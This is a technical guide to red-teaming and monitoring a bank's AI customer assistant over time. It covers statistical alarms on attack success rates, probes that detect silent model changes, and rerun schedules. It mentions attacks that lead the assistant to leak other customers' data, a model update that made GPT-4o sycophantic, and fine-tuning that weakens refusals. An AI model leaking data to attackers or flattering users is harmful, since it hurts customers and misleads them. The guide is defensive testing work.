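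Such a chart is slow to catch small, lasting changes. If the ASR rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the chart takes about 44 runs on average to show it, while a cumulative sum chart takes about ten. After each run, the bank subtracts the baseline plus half a standard deviation (5.22% here) from the ASR and adds the result to a running total that never goes below zero. The bank raises an alarm when the total exceeds five standard deviations, or 2.2 points. If the ASR settles at 5.9%, each run adds about 0.7 points and the alarm comes on the fourth run.

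Both charts need a well-measured baseline. They also work badly for the smallest groups, where five attacks with ten attempts each may produce no successes in most runs. For these groups, a person can read the transcripts of any successes instead.

### A decision rule written in advance

Arnob recommends setting the decision rule before the run, so that nobody can choose a convenient threshold after seeing the results. The bank's rule treats a severe failure differently from a shift in a rate.

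A severe failure is a new case in which another customer's data reaches the customer or the lookup tool returns that data to the model. An attempted lookup that the tool rejects still counts towards the ASR but isn't severe. One severe failure is enough to stop a release or start an incident, once a person has read the transcript and checked that the test setup didn't cause the failure, for example through a mock tool that returned data the real one would withhold.

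The bank doesn't need a significance test, because the transcript already shows that the leak can happen. It also shouldn't dismiss the leak if it can't reproduce it. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 90% chance of failing in all of ten further attempts, and it takes about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work again.

For rates, the bank could use this rule:

1. Raise an alarm if the overall ASR has risen by at least 1 point and the paired comparison is significant at the 1% level, if a group is significant under Holm's method, or if a control chart crosses its limit.
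2. After an alarm, rerun the affected cases within a day, along with the previous configuration if it is still available.
3. Treat the rise as a regression if it appears again in the new comparison.

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and the bank should apply a similar rule to refusals of benign cases. Rerunning the previous configuration matters because its earlier result may have been low by luck, in which case the new runs would look worse however many there were. The bank can always rerun it for the fallback and for changes to its own prompt, but not if the provider has changed something without changing the model ID.

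As with newly found attacks, the second measurement of a regression will often be smaller than the first. Kaplan's preliminary run showed a drop of about 18 points in one kind of behaviour, but a larger test with new questions showed a drop of 12 points.

Even without an alarm, the bank shouldn't report that nothing has changed. Suppose the ASR rose by 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.63. The 90% interval runs from −0.6 to +1.4, so the run is consistent with a rise of up to 1.4 points on these attacks. Kaplan reports a bound of this kind whenever a comparison finds no drift. This result would be good enough for a release if the bank could tolerate a rise of 2 points, but if it could tolerate only 1 point, it would need more attempts.

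### Responding to a failed run

The testers start by trying to reproduce the failure, sending the saved conversation again perhaps 50 times in new sessions. They then repeat this without the bank's guardrails to see which component is at fault. If the failure is severe, the bank should protect customers without waiting for the results.

The quickest protection is usually to block the harmful action. If the lookup tool returned B's data in A's session, the bank can fix the tool's permissions, or switch the tool off and send account questions to staff. Filtering the particular wording is a weaker measure, though it may help for a few hours. After any block, the bank should rerun the matched benign cases to find out how many legitimate customers the block turns away.

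If the failure appeared after one of the bank's own changes, rolling back that change is often the safest option. The manifest shows which prompt, help pages, guardrails and tool code to restore. For the fallback, the bank can also restore the old weights. For the hosted model, it can return to an earlier pinned model ID only if the provider still offers it, and it can't restore the provider's old filters. An old system prompt and a new model may never have been tested together, so the bank should run the failing cases and then the full regression set against whatever it restores.

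Switching to another model makes sense if the fault lies with the hosted model or its provider and the bank can't block it. The bank has a fallback ready, but it may be more vulnerable to the same attack. Before moving all customers across, the bank should check the fallback's latest full run and send the fallback the failing cases. The bank could also move only the account questions, or take the assistant offline.

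The bank should report the problem to the provider if the failure also occurs on the bare model, or if results changed while the bank's part of the manifest stayed the same. A useful report gives the model ID, the times, the request IDs, the settings and the success rates before and after, with the number of attempts. If the bank has zero retention, the provider can't look up the conversations, so the bank has to include the text of a few examples, again keeping some variants back.

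## Detecting changes between full runs

A full run takes 3,000 conversations per model, and people must read some of the answers, so the bank can't repeat it every day. But a hosted model can change at any time. Ristea and Mavroudis report that an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and that OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. A monthly full run would probably have missed it.

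Between full runs, the bank can use change probes, which are cheap queries that it repeats often to detect a shift in the output distribution of an endpoint (one model as served by one provider). If a probe detects a lasting shift, the bank brings the next full run forward. Researchers have developed several kinds of probe, and the three below differ mainly in how much of each answer they use.

### Comparing whole answers

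Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of answers, for example last month's and today's. In most of their experiments, they asked a model to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia and collected about ten answers per snippet, each up to 50 tokens long, at temperature 1. The test works like this:

1. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions where both have the same token.
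2. Average the counts for pairs within the old collection, for pairs within the new one, and for mixed pairs.
3. Add the two averages from within the collections and subtract twice the mixed average. The result measures the distance between the two distributions.
4. Shuffle the answers between the collections many times and recalculate the distance each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

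Suppose two old answers match in 12 positions on average, two new answers also match in 12, and an old and a new answer match in only 10. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. If the model hadn't changed, the distance would be close to zero. The shuffling in step 4 is a permutation test. It works because the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary if the model is the same, so the real distance should be similar to the distances after shuffling.

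With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected quantized or watermarked versions of a model with a median power of 77.4%.

### Tracking log probabilities

An answer shows which token the model picked, but not how close the alternatives came. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. A log probability of −0.69 means 50%, and −2.3 means 10%. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers as follows:

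1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output with its log probabilities.
2. Repeat this ten times in each of two periods. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest log probability in that reply.
3. Average each token's log probabilities within each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens.
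5. Use a permutation test to find out whether the result is larger than chance would produce.

For example, if the log probabilities of three tokens averaged −0.5, −1.6 and −2.4 last week and −0.6, −1.3 and −2.6 today, the absolute differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and the test statistic is 0.2. The repeats are necessary because rounding errors make the log probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model.

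Chauvin and colleagues measured accuracy on 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models, made by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding noise. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and Model Equality Testing 0.670. Log-probability tracking could detect as little as one step of ordinary fine-tuning, but it was less sensitive to fine-tuning that trains only a small adapter, which alters the model much less per step.

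### Waiting for a tie to break

Many APIs don't return log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore look for "border inputs", which are prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable.

At temperature *T*, one token is exp(*gap*/*T*) times as likely as another, where *gap* is the difference between the scores the model gives them. Two tied tokens each appear half the time. If *T* is 0.01 and an update raises one of their scores by 0.05, that token becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other. The same update would have no noticeable effect on a prompt where one token was already a full point ahead.

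To set up the probe, the tester sends very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature the API allows and keeps five whose first output token varies. The tester then sends each of the five prompts 50 times and records how often each first token appears. To check for a change later, the tester sends each prompt three more times. For each prompt, the tester adds up the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each token and halves the sum. The test statistic is the average of the five results.

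If the old split was 50–50, three identical replies give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives about 0.17. An unchanged model returns three identical replies a quarter of the time, so one prompt is weak evidence. But over many checks, the distance averages 0.25 for an intact tie and 0.5 for a broken one. This method scored an AUC of 0.90. After a real change, the old ties are usually gone, so the tester has to find new ones.

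| Method | Queries per test | AUC | Published yearly cost | Yearly cost of one complete test per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 250, up to 50 tokens each | 0.67 | $146 | About $1,430 |
| Log-probability tracking | 10, one token each | 0.92 | $0.14 | About $1.40 |
| Border-input tracking | 15, one token each | 0.90 | $2.20 | $2.20 |

The published costs assume hourly use at one set of prices for GPT-4.1. The $0.14 pays for only one query an hour, although a test needs ten, and the $146 pays for one answer per prompt. The last column corrects for this, assuming that the tester stores the old answers. Model Equality Testing also has a cheaper configuration, which runs at temperature zero and reached an AUC of 0.88 for $67 a year. The gap between 0.92 and 0.90 means little, because the two figures come from different sets of altered models. Those models all had at most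 9 billion weights, so the scores may not apply to a much larger hosted model.

Testing every hour at the 5% significance level would produce about 438 false alarms a year. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* by accumulating evidence over successive checks before declaring a change. Each check uses 800 short requests. In controlled tests, their system detected changes in model version, quantization or serving software at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

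### What the probes found on live services

Chauvin and colleagues tracked log probabilities on 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. The endpoints joined and left at different times, so the total is best counted in endpoint-years (one endpoint watched for one year).

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
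| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic and DeepSeek | 9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Total | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were on open-weight models. Each host chooses its own precision and serving software for these models, so their behaviour can change even though the weights are public and fixed.

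Nobody knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. The researchers asked some of the providers, but xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. One suspected change at Chutes was probably a superficial tokenizer edit, and two others appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same endpoint. The alarm rule compared adjacent 24-hour periods and required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average, so the alarms are unlikely to be due to chance, but the rule also misses small changes.

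The study could include only endpoints that return log probabilities. On the gateway OpenRouter, these were 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded. Anthropic's API didn't return log probabilities in March 2025, so the results don't cover Claude.

The zero for OpenAI and the dozens of system fingerprints that Ristea and Mavroudis counted for each of its model names could both be right. They collected fingerprints from March to May 2026, and OpenAI may have changed more by then. Even in the same weeks, a large pool of slightly different servers can produce many fingerprints while the average log probabilities stay the same from one day to the next. The zero also doesn't prove that OpenAI's endpoints never change. At a true rate of 0.43 changes per endpoint-year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 6.9 endpoint-years. One of the suspected changes at Azure was on GPT-4o, so an OpenAI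 model may change on another company's platform even when the same probe finds nothing at OpenAI.

The border-input study was much shorter. Chauvin and colleagues started with 93 endpoints, kept the 53 on which they found at least one tied prompt, and checked them once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this rule, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year. The log-probability study found 0.86, but the two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules and ran at different times of year. The endpoints in the border-input study were also cheap, averaging $0.38 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, so the rate may not apply to expensive flagship models.

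Outside evidence directly confirms one of the eight. The host Together AI announced in its changelog that it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion weights. Two more may be related to another redirect Together AI announced, although they occurred at other hosts.

### Obstacles on newer hosted models

The cheapest probes may not work on the bank's hosted model, because a provider can withhold log probabilities or require a minimum output length. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 when customers used it through OpenRouter, but not through OpenAI's own API. Paying for 16 tokens would make log-probability tracking about twelve times as expensive, but hourly tests would still cost only about $17 a year.

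Hidden reasoning is harder to get around. A reasoning model writes its private reasoning before its answer, so the first token the customer sees may come after hundreds of hidden ones. On two Amazon Bedrock endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues couldn't see the reasoning at all and had to give up. In a wider search, they found tied prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints at best. Their method also needs a temperature near zero, which customers can no longer set on some of the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

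For such a model, the bank can compare short visible answers at the provider's default settings. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses questions like "Name a random number between 1 and 100". GPT-4o's answers were spread over 42, 37 and 57, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47. Checking a model's identity this way gave an AUC of 0.971 when the reference answers came from the same mix of providers, and 0.880 when they came from a different provider. These figures measure how well the method tells different models apart, so the bank should expect to catch a swapped model more reliably than a small update.

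The fallback poses none of these problems, because the bank controls the inference engine and can turn on log probabilities. The bank can check the fallback's weights against their hashes, but a daily probe could still reveal that somebody has updated the engine or loaded the wrong chat template.

### Auditing for a substituted model

A provider might also serve a cheaper model than the one it sells. Testers can check for this by comparing an endpoint's answers with those of a trusted copy. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models this way and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1.

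A test can detect a difference even when the provider is honest. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, warn that differences in inference software alone can produce a positive result. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that honest providers choose their own sampling settings and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit flagged a different base model in 78% of trials and a small temperature change in only 8%, but flagged a large change in reasoning effort in 61%.

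A dishonest provider can make detection much harder by substituting only some of the answers. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, Model Equality Testing did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a quantized version. Accidental changes that affect only some answers can also be hard to detect. Infrastructure faults that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, and nobody noticed them for weeks.

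A provider could also recognise the audit queries, since a lone letter "x" arriving every hour is easy to spot, and use the genuine model only for those. Chauvin and colleagues reply that such tricks risk inconsistencies elsewhere and would badly damage a provider's reputation if discovered. Caching without any intent to deceive is a greater concern for the bank. Gao and colleagues note that Fireworks disclosed a system that reuses stored answers. With such a system, a repeated probe could return an answer stored before a change.

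Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either. Cai and colleagues learned at most the model's family and developer this way, and a system prompt could often make the model claim to be something else. They consider trusted hardware the most robust solution. In their test it reduced a busy server's throughput by less than 3%, so speed shouldn't be the main obstacle for providers.

### Why a probe can't replace attacks

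In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system flagged a change at the host Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had switched to another hardware provider. The answers had changed, but nobody showed that the model had become less safe. At another host, DeepInfra, nearly every check of one model in November triggered an alarm, so a bank using that endpoint would have started a full run after almost every check.

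The size of a shift is a poor guide to its effects. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance and the difference in accuracy on programming problems. The bank also can't assume that a harmless-looking update is safe, because Kaplan cites evidence that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can weaken a model's safety training.

The opposite error, missing a real change, is more dangerous. If the provider loosens the filter that blocks requests for other people's data, none of the probes described above would detect it, because the model's weights are the same and the filter never reacted to the letter "x". The bank can only detect a change in how the system handles attacks by sending some.

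### A daily subset for the bank

The bank therefore runs a small sample of adversarial cases every day, along the production path. It picks them from the regression set according to how they behaved in past full runs:

| Group | Cases | Conversations per day | What an alarm may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed about 40% of the time | 10 | 40 | The model has become easier or harder to attack |
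| Attacks that the provider's filter normally blocks | 10 | 10 | The provider has loosened its filter |
| Attacks that have never succeeded | 20 | 20 | There is a serious new weakness |
| Matched benign cases | 20 | 20 | The assistant has become stricter |
| Total | 60 | 90 | |

The borderline attacks serve the same purpose as tied prompts. A small change in the model would barely affect the success rate of an attack that fails 99.9% of the time, but it can noticeably raise or lower the rate of one that works 40% of the time. The bank chose these attacks partly because of chance results in earlier runs, so it should measure a new baseline for the group over the first two weeks.

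At 40%, the group averages 16 successes a day, with a standard deviation of about 3.1. The bank can track the daily count with a cumulative sum chart like the one for full runs, plus a second running total to detect falls. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats such monitoring as a trade-off between false alarms and delay. With the same settings as before, the chart would give a false alarm about once every 15 months. It would detect a rise from 40% to 50% in about a week, and to 60% in about three days.

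The other groups need simpler rules. If the filter normally blocks 99% of the attacks in its group, an alarm set at two or more unblocked attacks in a day would go off falsely less than twice a year. This rule works only if the provider's API reports its blocks. For attacks that have never succeeded, a person reads every success, and the rule for severe failures applies as in a full run. If a change let all 20 of these attacks succeed 10% of the time, the bank would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one success on the first day. If the change affected only four of them, the chance would be 34% a day and about 95% within a week.

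The benign cases matter because silent updates can make a model refuse more of the requests it used to support, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes. If the assistant normally refuses 2% of these cases, an alarm set at three refusals in one day would go off falsely two or three times a year. If the rate rose to 12%, the alarm would go off on about 44% of days.

The harness should also record how each conversation ended, for example with an answer, a refusal by the model, a block by a filter or a forbidden tool call. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests whose type of outcome differs between two versions of a system. This can reveal a change that doesn't show up in the attack success rate, such as when the model starts answering requests it used to refuse and only the bank's own guardrail stops the answers. The harness still has to score the answers, because their content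 can change while the type of outcome stays the same. It also has to allow for chance variation, as in full runs.

Ninety conversations a day add up to 2,700 a month, nearly as many as a full run. The bank runs this many so that it can learn of a problem within days. It can limit the human work by choosing cases that a program can score, including benign cases where the program looks for a known fact, such as the customer's own balance. It should also spread the conversations over the day to have a chance of catching faults that occur only at busy hours.

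The bank starts a full run when the daily subset of attacks raises an alarm or a probe shows a lasting change. If an endpoint's probe signals a change at nearly every check, the bank should ignore that probe and rely on the attacks. After completing the full run and accepting the new configuration, the bank measures new baselines for the daily subset and the probe.

The daily cases must never come from the held-out set, because developers will see alarms from them often enough to guess what they contain.

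## How often to rerun for hosted models and for open-weight snapshots

A full run tests one configuration with one set of attacks. Its result can go out of date for three separate reasons:

- The target changes. For example, a provider replaces the model behind an alias, loosens a filter or introduces a fault into its serving software.
- The organisation's application changes. Someone at the bank edits the system prompt, adds help pages or gives the assistant a new tool.
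- Attackers learn something. A technique appears that none of the bank's 200 attacks uses.

Rerunning the suite can reveal a change in the target or the application, but the bank has to write new cases to test a new technique.

Freezing a model's weights removes only part of the first problem. The inference engine, numerical precision and chat template can still affect the model's outputs. The bank's prompt and the attackers' knowledge can also change.

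The bank knows about most changes to its application in advance, so it can run the suite before they go live. But some changes bypass the normal process. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. According to company statements, rogue employees caused two of them and a bad update caused the other. The bank's harness should therefore rebuild the manifest every day and compare its hash with the one from the last full run. This check needs almost no resources and catches a changed prompt even if nobody tells the testers.

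### What a shorter interval buys

If the bank does a full run every *T* days, a lasting change goes unnoticed for *T*/2 days on average. That is 15 days with monthly runs and 3.5 days with weekly ones.

This assumes that the first run after the change detects it. If each run detects the change with probability *q*, the average delay is *T*(1/*q* − 1/2), because the bank waits an average of *T*/2 days for the first run and another *T* days for each run that misses the change. With monthly runs, the average delay is 22.5 days if *q* is 0.8 and 45 days if *q* is 0.5.

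Splitting the bank's monthly run into four weekly runs, each with a quarter of the attempts, would reduce the average detection delay only from 22.5 to about 21 days. The standard error of each run would double, so a change that the monthly run detects 80% of the time would show up in only about 29% of weekly runs. The bank would also have four times as many chances of a false alarm. More frequent runs help much more if each one stays the same size.

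Temporary faults are harder to catch. If a fault lasts *d* days and *d* is less than *T*, the chance that a run happens during the fault is *d*/*T*. For a four-day fault, this is 57% with weekly runs and 13% with monthly ones. Multiplying this chance by *q* gives the chance of detecting the fault.

How much a shorter interval helps also depends on how often the target changes. The two field studies described earlier suggest quite different rates. The table assumes that changes happen independently at a constant rate and that every run detects them.

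| Changes per endpoint-year | Basis | Chance of at least one in a year | Unnoticed days per year, monthly runs | Unnoticed days per year, weekly runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Highest rate reasonably consistent with no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years at OpenAI | 33% | 6 | 1.4 |
| 0.86 | Average in the log-probability study | 58% | 13 | 3 |
| 2.4 | Average in the border-input study | 91% | 36 | 8 |

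The rate of 2.4 may be too low for the endpoints in that study, because Chauvin and colleagues' four-day rule excluded changes near the start or end of the 23 days. Allowing for this raises the rate to about 3.5.

Endpoints also varied widely around the average of 0.86. The 37 suspected changes affected 29 endpoints, and one model at the host Nebius had three between August and October 2025. The rates by type of provider are more useful to the bank. The hosts of open-weight models had 34 suspected changes in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about 1.1 a year. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about 0.27 a year.

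With only three events, the true rate for the second group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.8. Still, the bank should probably expect fewer changes from a pinned flagship model than from an open-weight model on another company's servers. Most of these changes may have had no effect on safety, so a day with an unnoticed change is not necessarily dangerous.

### Three episodes as a test of the calendar

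#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out a model update on Friday 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, for instance validating users' doubts or urging them to act impulsively. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce this behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

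OpenAI's account mentions only ChatGPT, but some API customers probably got the update too. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the API alias chatgpt-4o-latest pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. Willison (2025) writes that OpenAI had updated that alias along with ChatGPT a month earlier and promised to bring the improvements to a dated model weeks later. Customers using a dated model ID therefore probably avoided the April update.

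#### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and servers behind Claude. All three affected the Claude API.

The first fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for very long inputs. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August made it much more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on its own platform on 16 September. The fault also affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and a tiny fraction on Google's Vertex AI.

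The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third interfered with the choice of the next token. Neither affected Bedrock or Vertex AI.

#### The Claude Code changes of spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the programming tool to three changes the company made. It had lowered the default reasoning effort, accidentally kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour, and told the model to write shorter messages.

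The API was unaffected, so an assistant like the bank's would have behaved as before. But the changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, so an assistant built with it could have had problems.

#### Would a run have fallen in time?

The table gives the chance that at least one scheduled run would have taken place during each episode, with a month counted as 30 days.

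| Episode | Dates | Days | Weekly runs | Monthly runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 25–29 April 2025 | 4 | 57% | 13% |
| Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests, up to the first fix | 5 August–4 September 2025 | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| The worst part of the misrouting | 29 August–4 September 2025 | 6 | 86% | 20% |
| Stray characters, Opus 4 and 4.1 | 25–28 August 2025 | 3 | 43% | 10% |
| Stray characters, Sonnet 4 | 25 August–2 September 2025 | 8 | 100% | 27% |
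| Faulty token choice, Haiku 3.5 | 25 August–4 September 2025 | 10 | 100% | 33% |
| Lower effort in Claude Code | 4 March–7 April 2026 | 34 | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code | 26 March–10 April 2026 | 15 | 100% | 50% |
| Shorter messages in Claude Code | 16–20 April 2026 | 4 | 57% | 13% |

Weekly runs do much better, but a run during a fault could easily have missed it. When the misrouting affected 0.8% of requests, it would have hit only about 16 of the bank's 2,000 attack attempts. Even when it affected 16%, if it had raised the attack success rate on those requests from 5% to 10%, the overall rate would have risen by only 0.8 points, less than the 1-point rise needed to trigger the bank's alarm.

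Anthropic had the same difficulty. Its own evaluations didn't show the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and promised to run quality checks continuously on its production systems.

The bank's daily subset follows the same idea, and it would have run several times during every episode in the table. But the subset can take several days to detect a rise in successful attacks. It could have caught the GPT-4o update only if the update had made the assistant much easier to attack. OpenAI's account doesn't include attack success rates, so readers can't tell from it whether that happened.

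The Claude Code episode shows why the bank should do a full run even when it changes one line of its own prompt. Anthropic spent several weeks testing an instruction to write shorter messages and found no regression. Later, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

### Open weights on the bank's servers and elsewhere

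When an organisation rents an open-weight model from an outside host, the host can change the serving software or point the model's name to a different version. The system is therefore not frozen, and the rerun schedule for hosted models applies. Its one advantage over other hosted models is that the host may return log probabilities, which the cheapest probe requires.

On the bank's own servers, the target should change only when the bank changes it. Two changes need particular care.

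#### Fine-tuning

The bank might want to fine-tune its fallback model on old support chats so that it answers more like the bank's staff. In those chats, the staff nearly always helped, because nearly all the customers were genuine. Training on thousands of such examples could also make the model more helpful to attackers.

Chauvin and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning in one area affects a model's answers in others. The paper is titled *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* The bank can't tell from this how much safety its own model would lose, because the loss could depend on the model, the data and the length of training.

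The bank also shouldn't rely on a change probe to warn it. When Chauvin and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model, 256 steps of adapter training moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. A change too small for the probe to detect could still weaken borderline refusals.

The bank can measure the effect directly by running the same snapshot with and without the adapter on the same day. It should run the whole regression set both ways before any customer uses the new version. If the attack success rate rises, it can add examples of proper refusals to the training data and retrain. Each retraining produces a different model, which needs its own full run.

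#### Engine upgrades

A seemingly routine upgrade to the inference engine can introduce errors, as the third Claude fault shows. The software chooses each token from a list of the most likely candidates. On Google's AI chips, some steps in finding those candidates used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. The steps sometimes gave different results for which token was most likely, and that token could then be dropped from the list.

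Anthropic worked around one case of this problem in December 2024. In August 2025, it rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a separate bug that sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens return completely wrong results. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and switching on debugging tools could make it appear or disappear.

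A similar bug could weaken refusals. Suppose a model would begin its answer to an attack with "Sorry" 90% of the time and with "Sure" 10% of the time. If the software drops the most likely token, only "Sure" is left. Anthropic doesn't report that this happened with Claude.

After an engine upgrade, the bank should do its full run at a realistic load, with many conversations in progress at once, because sending one request at a time might never trigger a bug that depends on batch size.

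### New attacks on an old snapshot

A hosted provider can respond to a newly published jailbreak by changing its model or filters. Chauvin and colleagues list this among the reasons an endpoint's behaviour may change. Such a change may protect the bank's customers, even if the provider doesn't announce it.

The developer may release a safer version, but no vendor can patch the copy on the bank's servers. An attack that works on that copy will keep working until the bank blocks it with a guardrail or tool permission, or moves to a newer model. Meanwhile, the bank would keep getting the same passing result from the regression set every month, even though the attack works.

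The bank therefore also needs a schedule for finding newly published attacks. If the testers search once a quarter, they will find a new attack about 45 days after it is published, on average. If someone spends an hour searching every week, the average falls to 3.5 days. The search should cover the fallback's whole model family, because an attack on one release may also work on others.

The testers can try out a new attack in only 200 conversations by writing ten variants aimed at the bank's forbidden outcomes and running each one ten times on both models. They add any variant that works to the next version of the suite. If a variant exposes customer data, the bank immediately applies its rule for severe failures.

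Testing only published attacks could miss techniques that fraudsters keep to themselves. The bank should also have adaptive attackers test both models every quarter, perhaps for two days each time.

### What the guidance says about frequency

The guidance described earlier emphasises retesting after changes more than retesting at fixed intervals. IMDA, for example, ties full retesting to significant changes. It also recommends scheduled reviews, but someone still has to decide how often to hold them.

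Srivastava and colleagues likewise argue that red teaming has to happen in cycles, especially after a structural change to the application, but they don't specify an interval in days or weeks.

*Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control* (Panin, 2026) recommends a baseline of ten prompts for workflows that affect revenue or liability, with monthly records of the outputs and error rates. It is an opinion piece by the head of a company that sells AI hardware, and it offers no evidence for the monthly interval. Ten prompts are also too few for a security test. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 40% if each attack works 5% of the time and 80% if each works 15% of the time, so one success would be very weak evidence that the model had become easier to attack.

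Panin also cites a 2024 study by Ma, Yang and Kästner that supports testing after every model update. In that study, 58.8% of combinations of prompt and model lost accuracy after an API update, and 70.2% of those (about 41% of all combinations) lost more than 5 percentage points. These accuracy figures don't show how often an update makes a model easier to attack.

A bank should also check its regulations and contracts, since a fixed interval there would override its own calculations.

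### A schedule for four cases

Most of the cost of a run is staff time. Suppose an average conversation uses 6,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, including any hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* lists a price of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At that price, a conversation costs 4.5 cents and a full run of 3,000 conversations costs $135. If testers spend six hours on each run at $80 an hour, their time adds $480, which brings the total to $615. The bank runs its judge on its own servers, so it pays no fee for scoring.

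At the same price, the daily subset costs about $4 a day in model fees. An hour a week to review its results brings the total to about $5,600 a year.

These figures also give a rough way to choose *T*. Let *C* be the cost of a full run, *λ* the number of harmful changes per year that the other checks miss, and *H* the cost of each day that such a change goes unnoticed. The yearly cost of runs and unnoticed changes is

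365*C*/*T* + *λHT*/2

and it is lowest when

*T* = √(730*C*/(*λH*)).

With a *C* of $615, a *λ* of 0.2 and an *H* of $2,500, the best interval is about 30 days. The bank can only guess at *λ* and *H*, but bad guesses do less harm because the formula takes a square root. For example, if an unnoticed day costs ten times as much, the best interval only shrinks to about 9 days.

The schedule below is a proposal based on the calculations and evidence above. No experiment has shown that these intervals are best.

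| Case | Change probe | Daily subset | Scheduled full run | Events that start an extra full run | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | Hourly if the API allows it, otherwise short answers every day | Yes | Every two weeks | The provider updates the alias, or a check raises an alarm | $29,000 |
| Pinned hosted model | The same | Yes | Monthly | A check raises an alarm, or the bank moves to a new model | $18,000 |
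| Open weights on an outside host | Hourly | Yes | Monthly, or every two weeks if no probe works | The host announces a change, or a check raises an alarm | $14,000 |
| Self-served snapshot | Daily, plus a hash check whenever the server starts | Once a week is enough | Every three months, with new attacks added | The bank changes the weights, adapter, precision, template or engine | $8,000 |

In all four cases, the bank also does a full run before it changes the system prompt, tools or guardrails. The daily subset is enough for a small correction to a help page.

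The costs include six extra runs a year for the bank's own changes, plus six for updates to the alias and two for each of the other cases. Costs for the outside host are based on the average prices in the border-input study. Costs for the self-served snapshot cover only staff time, with half an hour a week for the subset. The probes barely affect the totals, since hourly monitoring in the border-input study would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

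With a pinned hosted model and a self-served fallback, the bank would spend about $26,000 a year. Four two-day sessions with adaptive attackers would add about $5,000 if one person runs them. Model fees make up only about $4,000 of the total, so the bank would save more by scoring answers automatically than by finding a cheaper model.

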